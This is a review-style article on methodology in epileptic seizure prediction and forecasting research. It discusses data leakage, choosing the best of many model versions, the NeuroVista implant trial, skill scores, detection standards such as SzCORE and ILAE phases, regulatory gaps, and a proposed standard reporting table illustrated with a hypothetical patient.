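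Without a proper test, readers would have seen the results on the development data, where the system predicted 93% of seizures with 0.95 false alarms an hour at the chosen settings. Part of the drop to 74.2% in the test comes from a flaw that Dana and Ahmed disclose. Because of how they split the data, 93% of the patients used to set the threshold had also contributed training data, so the system probably looked too good when they chose the threshold. The test patient was excluded from every step.

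They also left out four patients with unusually high or low shares of preictal data, but the system predicted 69% of seizures with or without them. A greater concern is that the AUC for single eight-second pieces was 0.485, about the same as guessing. Dana and Ahmed correctly argue that raising alarms over a half-hour window is a different task from ranking single pieces, but an AUC that low fits with the small advantage over a blind device.

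### Borrowing data from the future

A study can also use information that a device would not yet have. The simplest case is splitting short pieces of EEG randomly into training and test sets. Dana and Ahmed's pieces are eight seconds long and start every two seconds, so neighbouring pieces share three-quarters of their signal. A random split would put near-copies of the test pieces into the training set, which they avoided by splitting by patient.

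*A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction* (Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues, 2024) found only 21 articles that tested models on patients absent from the training data, about 4% of the field. Training a model on a patient's past and testing it on the same patient's future is realistic for a device, so the other 96% did not necessarily leak data. Cross-validation can break this chronological order. Brinkmann and colleagues divided each dog's recording into five parts and tested on each in turn, so the model tested on the first part had been trained on the four later parts.

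Forecasts based on cycles can also use future data, though less obviously. Bursts of abnormal activity between seizures rise and fall over a day and over several days, and seizures are more likely at certain phases of these cycles. Researchers find these cycles by smoothing the recorded activity. A five-day average centred on Wednesday includes Thursday and Friday, so a forecast made on Wednesday from that average uses data from the next two days. An average of the five days ending on Wednesday uses no future data, but it describes the cycle as it was around Monday, a delay of a fifth of the cycle if the cycle lasts ten days.

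*Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* compared two sets of forecasts, using long-term recordings from brain implants in 18 patients. One set used filters that included future data, and the other used filters limited to past data.

| Hourly forecasts | Past and future data | Past data only |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Time in warning | 35% | 60% |
| Patients with above-chance results | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

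For daily forecasts, the models that used only past data did no better than chance. The study attributes the drop in performance to the delay and to the distortion of the cycle near the present. Because the patients and the forecasting method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that a hidden advantage, here the use of future data, can produce most of a result. But the finding covers only one way of extracting cycles from one kind of recording, and hourly forecasts still beat chance in most patients.

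This kind of leak matters more when the filter is longer. Dana and Ahmed also filtered the EEG forwards and backwards, but for signals above 0.5 Hz their filter uses only seconds of future data, which hardly matters for a warning five minutes ahead.

### Five patients and twelve versions

In a pseudo-prospective test, researchers run stored recordings through a system as if they were arriving live. Acharya and colleagues did this in 2025 with six existing prediction models and continuous intracranial EEG from five hospital patients. They varied the alarm threshold, plotted sensitivity against time in warning and measured the area under the curve. Each warning lasted 30 minutes. Because warnings block one another, a chance predictor scores about 0.3 to 0.4 on this measure instead of 0.5.

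The existing models had a median area of about 0.35, no better than chance. Studies that use selected pieces of EEG often report AUCs above 0.8, but the two measures have different chance levels, so the gap between them overstates the decline in performance.

Acharya's team then added models that forecast how the EEG and the estimated risk would develop over the next few minutes. The median area rose to about 0.5, and the mean improvement was 51%. This part of the study is much weaker evidence because, for each patient and each existing model, the team compared 12 versions on the test recordings and reported the best. One of the 12 was the existing model alone, so the reported change could never be negative.

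In 29 of the 30 combinations of patient and model, at least one other version beat the existing model. If all 12 versions, including the existing model, had been equally good and only luck separated them, the existing model would have come first in one case in 12, and another version would have won in about 27 or 28 of the 30. The 29 wins are therefore almost no evidence of whether the additions help. They may still help, but showing that would require choosing the version on earlier seizures and testing it on later ones.

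The split between training and test data was not strictly chronological either. The team trained on the first three lead seizures plus one or two others chosen at random, some of which could have come after the test seizures.

### The NeuroVista trial

The trial that Cook and colleagues reported in 2013 remains the main test in which patients received warnings before their seizures. NeuroVista, which made the device, funded the trial. It was designed mainly to test the device's safety, and secondarily the accuracy of its warnings.

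DiLorenzo and colleagues describe the tests an algorithm had to pass before a patient could receive warnings. The team first collected recordings from the patient and trained a personal algorithm. The red light, which signaled a high likelihood of seizure, then had to catch more than 65% of seizures and beat chance. The blue light, which signaled a low likelihood, had to miss fewer seizures than chance would.

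Surgeons implanted the device in 15 people. One had it removed before training because a wire under the skin caused discomfort. The algorithms failed for three of the other 14, and the remaining 11 entered the phase in which they could see the lights. One of the 11 had the device removed after an infection, leaving ten with results at four months.

| Patient | Confirmed seizures | Seizures under a red light | Time under a red light |
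|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 86% | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 58 | 56% | 29% |
| 8 | 36 | 63% | 28% |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% |
| 11 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
| 13 | 26 | 57% | 28% |
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% |

The average sensitivity was 66%, but six of the ten patients had a sensitivity below the 65% their algorithms had needed to pass. Pooling all the seizures gives a lower sensitivity, about 53%, because the patients with the best results had few seizures. Some decline after the trial period was to be expected, because good luck during that period makes an algorithm more likely to pass but doesn't last. The patients' EEG may also have changed.

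The two perfect scores differ greatly as evidence. Patient 2's red light was on 31% of the time, so a chance predictor would have had about a 3% probability of catching all three seizures. Patient 14's was on only 3% of the time, which lowers that probability to about one in 37,000. Patient 10's 54% is also strong evidence, since it covers 109 seizures and the red light was on only 17% of the time. Patient 9's algorithm did little better than chance.

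The choice of which seizures to score also affected sensitivity. The table includes only seizures that the patient, a witness or an audio recording had confirmed. Adding others that looked equivalent on the EEG lowered the average sensitivity from 66% to 61%, and patient 11's from 56% to 39%. The team reported both sets of figures.

The blue light passed its test in five of the ten patients. In four, no seizure came during a blue light, and in the fifth the light was correct 98% of the time. The result is less impressive for patients 2 and 14, who each had only three seizures in the period, because a light that was always blue would also have been correct nearly all the time.

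The trial found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months. According to a commentary quoted in Medical Xpress' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* (2013), the trial was the first demonstration that seizures can be predicted prospectively, but it was unclear whether the performance was good enough for clinical use. The results also cover only a short period of each algorithm's use. Many patients needed their algorithm retrained about every four months, and Chen and colleagues point out that the trial did not report how retraining affected accuracy.

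## What a standard report of a seizure-prediction system would contain

The NeuroVista team published its results patient by patient, but most studies don't give readers enough detail to check a score that way. Of the 17 scalp EEG studies that Alasade and colleagues reviewed, four gave no false-alarm figure and only three gave time in warning. The reviewers rated eight of the studies at high risk of bias, nine as unclear and none as low, often because the papers didn't explain how training and test data were kept apart. They want future studies to report the prediction horizon, the warning window and the alarm rule in a standard way.

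### Eighteen forecasting studies and the guidelines drawn from them

Carmo and colleagues systematically measured how well seizure forecasting works. The 18 studies they reviewed covered 419 patients and 43 distinct algorithms, but only 23 algorithms had results the team could pool for the AUC, and only 12 for the Brier skill score. The mean AUC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.75). The mean skill score was 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23), where 0 means no better than always forecasting the patient's average risk and 1 means a perfect forecast.

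These averages combine very different studies. Some calculated the AUC from sensitivity and the false positive rate, others from sensitivity and the time spent in false warning. More than 97% of the variation in both measures came from differences between studies, not sampling error, and neither the length of the forecast nor the type of test explained it. Within single studies, the type of test sometimes mattered. Hourly forecasts by Stirling and colleagues had an AUC of 0.74 in cross-validation and 0.65 when tested only on later data, but the AUC of Xiong and colleagues' hourly forecasts rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Both teams had fewer patients in the later test.

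Carmo's team proposed guidelines under three headings:

- **Data source.** Test new methods on public recordings, and publish privately collected ones where possible.
- **Analysis.** State the forecast horizon, which is the period that each forecast covers. Only eight of the 18 studies did. The team recommends no particular value and refers developers to surveys of what patients want. It also recommends testing on data recorded after the training data.
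- **Reporting.** Give both yes-or-no measures and probabilistic ones, preferably those that earlier studies used most.

The last recommendation makes papers easier to compare, but a popular measure may not be informative. The guidelines also don't cover which seizures count, which hours researchers may leave out or how to treat repeated alarms. A team could follow every item and still score a device mostly on the later seizures in clusters.

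### What a skill score of 0.13 means

If a patient has a seizure in a share q of the forecast periods, the Brier skill score is

BSS = 1 − BS / [q(1 − q)],

where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and q(1 − q) is the score for giving the average risk every time. The Brier score also splits into parts. Apart from two small terms that come from grouping the forecasts,

BS = calibration error − resolution + q(1 − q).

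Calibration error measures how far the stated risks are from the observed seizure frequencies, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate high-risk periods from low-risk ones.

Suppose a patient has seizures on 10 of 100 days. Two forecasters label the same 20 days high-risk, and those days include 6 of the 10 seizure days. The forecasters differ only in the risk they assign to those 20 days.

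| | Risk stated on the 20 days | Risk stated on the other 80 | AUC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.080 | 0.11 |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.098 | −0.09 |

The first forecaster is close to both of the review's averages. Someone using it would be on alert 20 days in every 100, and 14 of those days would pass without a seizure. The second raises the same alarms as the first at any threshold between 5% and 30%, so the two have the same sensitivity, false alarms and AUC. Only the skill score differs, and the difference matters because a patient told the risk is 60% when it is 30% might cancel a trip or take medicine unnecessarily.

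### Software that fixes the procedure

Several members of the same group then built *SeFEF* to make the guidelines easier to follow. The user prepares the data and trains a model, and the software does the rest:

1. It labels the training data. In the published trial, the preictal label covered 60 minutes and ended 10 minutes before the seizure.
2. It splits the recording in time order. By default, the first third is for training, and the training set and each test set must contain at least three lead seizures, with a seizure-free interval of 4 hours.
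3. It averages the model's output over short stretches, for example five minutes, takes the highest average from the past hour and issues it as the forecast for the next hour.
4. It calculates yes-or-no and probabilistic scores.
5. It fills in a model card, a standard sheet that records the data, the forecast horizon, the training and test procedure and the results.

The test keeps the doubtful minutes that were dropped from training, which is a strength. The scoring is less strict about advance warning, because a forecast issued at 10:00 covers everything up to 11:00, so a seizure at 10:01 counts as predicted. Taking the highest average also raises the forecasts, which could make them overstate the risk.

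The developers tried the software with three simple models on wristband recordings from six people, about 993 days in total. The hourly Brier scores averaged 0.01 to 0.02, but scores this low are easy to get when hardly any hour contains a seizure. The hourly skill scores averaged 0.00 for a model based on seizure cycles and −1.12 for the two models that used body signals, mostly because one patient scored about −6. The average daily skill scores were all negative. The developers weren't trying to build good models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a wristband can forecast seizures.

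The comparison with the naive forecast is also slightly too hard on the model, because that forecast uses the seizure frequency in the test period itself, which nobody could have known beforehand. The Napkin rule is a fairer comparison because it uses only past days, so a small negative skill score doesn't show that a model would have done worse than the Napkin rule.

The developers call the trial a proof of concept. It had one user, one dataset and no statistical comparison between models. The developers had the impression that the software saved time, but they did not measure this. The software also could not record how many versions the researchers tried, which is the most awkward fact about many studies, because tuning happens outside the software.

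### What detection standards can lend

Seizure detection has gone further towards common rules than seizure prediction has. *SzCORE* (2024) proposes shared file formats, ways of splitting the data and performance measures for testing detection algorithms on EEG. *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, a guide from the Swiss university EPFL, explains the scoring. Any overlap between the algorithm's mark and the expert's counts as a detection, with a tolerance of 30 seconds before the seizure and 60 seconds after it. The scoring merges marks less than 90 seconds apart and splits marks longer than five minutes.

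The tolerance would be unsuitable for prediction, because an alarm 20 seconds before onset is acceptable as a detection but almost useless as a warning. Prediction also has no counterpart to the expert's mark, since nobody can mark the start of a preictal state. The largest public collection that EPFL lists has 4,029 seizures from 675 people, but its files average about ten minutes, too short to test a 30-minute warning window.

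Other parts of SzCORE also suit prediction well. It requires that a personal model train only on data recorded before the test, and it reports both segment-level and event-level scores. Its rule of splitting events longer than five minutes is useful because a detector that wrongly stays on for an hour gets 12 false alarms instead of one. For prediction, time in warning similarly accounts for how long false warnings last.

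*Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), a guideline for the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE) and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology, grades studies from phase 0 to phase 4. Phase 3, the strongest test of accuracy, requires a prospective study at several centres with at least 30 seizures from at least 20 patients, real-time analysis, an algorithm and alarm threshold fixed in advance, and experts checking video or video-EEG. Three of the 28 studies accepted as evidence met those criteria. Their devices detected 90% to 96% of convulsive seizures with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day, and the guideline recommends wearables only for these seizures.

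Prediction studies need the algorithm and threshold to be fixed in advance, but they also need more seizures per patient. Thirty seizures from 20 people is an average of 1.5 each, which is enough for detection because convulsions shake the arm in much the same way in most people. A predictor usually has to learn each patient's own pattern, and one or two seizures are too few to judge whether it has. NeuroVista had the opposite problem, with 323 confirmed seizures but only ten patients in its four-month results.

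### No standard for prediction yet

No professional body or regulator appears to have set a standard for seizure prediction or forecasting by December 2026. Viana, McWilliam and colleagues (2025), in *How to report neurotechnology and artificial intelligence studies in epilepsy*, list 12 existing guidelines and recommendations, including one for testing seizure detectors and a general one for medical prediction models (TRIPOD+AI), but none for seizure prediction. Some of their own recommendations, based on 1,059 reviewer comments on 67 manuscripts, also apply to seizure prediction, such as tuning only on training or validation data. One pitfall they describe is a forecasting study whose inputs depend on future data. The recommendations don't mention prediction horizons or warning windows.

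The American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (2026), issued in June with two patient organisations, supports detection devices and calls for standard outcome measures and reporting, but it doesn't cover prediction.

Regulators have the same gap. The FDA (2025), the US regulator, cleared EpiWatch, a smartwatch system, under an existing class for seizure monitors that use signals other than EEG. Minder, an implant under the scalp, is approved to acquire, transmit and store EEG so that a doctor can monitor the patient remotely, according to the copy of the FDA record in Innolitics' *Minder System* (2025). An ILAE report, *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care* (Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026), describes Minder as a forecasting system that the FDA recently approved, but the FDA record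 doesn't support this. Dallas Innovates' *With U.S. HQ in Dallas, Epiminder Gets FDA Authorization for Implantable Monitor* reports that the manufacturer itself described AI forecasting as a future software product. So the FDA did not have to decide how accurate a forecast should be.

That may change, but probably not soon. The FDA has put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, but the plan covers medical devices in general.

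### A reporting table

For each setting in the earlier sections, a standard report would give the value, the reason for choosing it, and the results with other values.

| Setting | What to state | How to justify it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free interval | The interval, and the number of seizures, lead seizures and clusters | The patient's own gaps between seizures | 1, 4, 8, 24 and 72 hours, where the recording is long enough |
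| Prediction horizon | The latest moment at which an alarm still counts | The time that the response takes | 5 seconds, 5 minutes and 30 minutes |
| Warning window | The earliest moment at which an alarm counts, and how long the user sees the warning | What the user or device does while it is on | 10 minutes to 4 hours, with time in warning for each |
| Preictal label | Its length and its distance from the seizure | Results on training data | One shorter and one longer label |
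| Excluded data | Hours left out of training and, separately, out of the test | Hours when the device would really be silent | The same test with nothing left out |
| Gaps | Hours without a signal, and seizures soon after a gap | The rule for seizures with too little recording before them | Results with and without those seizures |
| Repeated alarms | Whether a new alarm extends the warning, counts again or does nothing | What the device would do | Each alarm scored separately |
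| Baseline | A chance predictor with the same time in warning, and a rule based on past seizures | The same horizon, window and alarm rule as the system | A shuffle that keeps the clusters |
| Choices fixed before the test | The data behind each choice, and the number of versions tried | Data that the test doesn't include | Results for every version |
| Each patient | Seizures, hits, false alarms, hours and time in warning | Rules for excluding patients, set in advance | Averages with and without the excluded patients |

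Ten rows per patient would take up a lot of space in a journal article. Researchers could leave out many of them if they published two lists for each patient, the times of all seizures and the times of all alarms, along with the hours when the recorder was off. Anyone could then rescore the system with a different interval, horizon or window. EPFL's annotation file is already a suitable format, since it holds the start and duration of each event and works for both the expert's marks and the algorithm's. The lists could give times in hours from the start of the recording, so they needn't contain dates. For probability forecasts, the second list would hold each forecast and its time.

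The lists wouldn't show how the researchers trained the model or how many versions they discarded. The researchers have to report both themselves, ideally in a plan they publish before the test.

### One patient, two reports

A hypothetical patient wears a device for 30 days, but it is off on days 22 and 23. The patient had no seizures in the week before the test.

| Seizure | Time since the previous seizure | Notice given by the last alarm |
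|---|---|---|
| Day 4, 08:00 | More than 7 days | 3 hours |
| Day 4, 14:00 | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Day 4, 20:00 | 6 hours | 40 minutes |
| Day 12, 09:30 | More than 7 days | 40 minutes |
| Day 19, 02:00 | More than 6 days | No alarm |
| Day 19, 07:30 | 5.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Day 19, 13:00 | 5.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Day 19, 18:30 | 5.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| Day 27, 16:00 | More than 7 days | 3 hours |

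Besides these eight alarms, the device raised six within four hours after a seizure, none of which was followed by another seizure, and 14 at other times. Two teams score the same 28 alarms.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free interval | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Prediction horizon | None | 10 minutes |
| Warning window | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| Preictal label | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
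| Excluded from the false-alarm count | 4 hours on either side of every seizure | Nothing |
| Two days without data | Counted as time without alarms | Left out |
| Repeated alarms | Overlapping warnings merge | Each alarm counts |
| Baseline | None | Chance predictor with the same time in warning: 4% |
| Choices fixed before the test | Not stated | All, on earlier recordings |
| **Seizures predicted** | **8 of 9 (89%)** | **1 of 4 (25%)** |
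| False alarms a day | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Time in warning | 14% | 5% |

The second team also reports that the device predicted four of the five later seizures. Neither team made an arithmetic mistake, but a reader who saw only one report would get a misleading idea of the device. Changing the interval and the timing of the warning separately shows where the difference comes from.

| | All nine seizures count (4-hour interval) | Only the first in each cluster counts (24-hour interval) |
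|---|---|---|
| No horizon, 4-hour window | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| 10-minute horizon, 60-minute window | 5 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

In the top right cell, with four-hour warnings, the device would be on alert for 15% of the recorded time, and a matched chance predictor would catch three or more of the four lead seizures only about 1% of the time. The device may therefore have some ability to identify periods of several hours when a seizure is more likely, though it can't identify the hour. The first team's 89% overstates that ability, and the second team's 25% doesn't reflect it. However, four seizures are very few, and the 1% would be weaker evidence if someone had picked the four-hour window after seeing the alarms.

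### One set of values or a range

A standard report would give sensitivity over a range of values, as Winterhalder and colleagues did with the seizure prediction characteristic, because no single set of values suits a stimulator, a fast-acting drug and a person deciding whether to drive. It would also give sensitivity at different alarm thresholds, because the figure at one threshold can misdescribe the system. In one of the studies that Alasade's team reviewed, Segal and colleagues recalibrated a system until its false alarms fell from 5.60 to 0.45 an hour, and its sensitivity fell from 100% to 55%.

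Fixed values let readers compare papers. If each team reports a range that suits its own device, the ranges may not overlap. A range also lets researchers pick the best result for their headline.

Before the test, a team could name one combination of horizon and window as its main result, chosen for the device it has in mind, and also report a combination that every study shares. A 5-minute horizon with a 30-minute window is the natural choice for the shared combination, because many studies already use it. The shared values would be arbitrary, and teams would probably start tuning their systems to them. That seems acceptable, provided that nobody treats a good score on the shared values as proof that a device is useful.

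Probability forecasts avoid some of these choices. Andrzejak and colleagues favour them over yes-or-no predictions, with chance models for comparison. A calibrated forecast needs no alarm threshold, no rule for merging warnings and no judgement of whether a single warning was right, but it must state the period it covers. A 10% risk over the next day is about 0.4% an hour if the risk is constant, so a patient can't use either number without knowing its period. Researchers must still decide whether to count seizures within a cluster and whether to score the hours just after a seizure.

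Calibration is also hard to measure in one person. Checking whether a stated risk of 20% is right takes many periods with that forecast and a fair number of seizures among them. In its trial, *SeFEF* required only three lead seizures in each test set, and it warns that so few events make the calibration figures unreliable. Long recordings and pooling patients both help, but a pooled result can hide a patient whose forecasts are badly wrong.

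### What patients would accept

Patients disagree about how much warning they want and how many false alarms they would accept, so surveys can't settle the values either. *SeFEF* describes a survey in which Chiang and colleagues asked patients, caregivers and health workers about ways of displaying a forecast. Respondents made the fewest mistakes with a circular chart of the hours, but how well they read the displays depended on seizure frequency. Whether hourly or daily displays were useful depended on whether the person's seizures followed a cycle. This is a reason to report results by seizure frequency as well as an average over everyone.

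Karoly, Stirling and colleagues (2026), in *Seizure forecasting: The long and winding road to clinical translation*, note that patients differ in their preferences and tolerance of risk, and argue that nobody can judge a forecast's performance without considering its intended use. Helping a hospital choose a week for diagnostic monitoring is a low-risk use, and a mediocre forecast might be good enough. Adjusting medicines or brain stimulation is riskier and needs a higher standard. They call for prospective tests against transparent benchmarks, but set no numerical thresholds. They also suggest that regulators may want to look beyond seizure counts to anxiety, quality of life and patients' sense of control. The review carries some weight because its authors include both Stirling and Daniel Goldenholz, who were on opposite sides of the dispute over the Napkin rule.

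Their concern about misplaced trust in low-risk periods is a reason to add a line to the reporting table. Studies of any device that tells users when they are safe should report how many seizures occurred during those periods and how much of the time the periods covered. A person who goes swimming while the blue low-risk light is on depends more on that seizure count than on the sensitivity of the red warning light.
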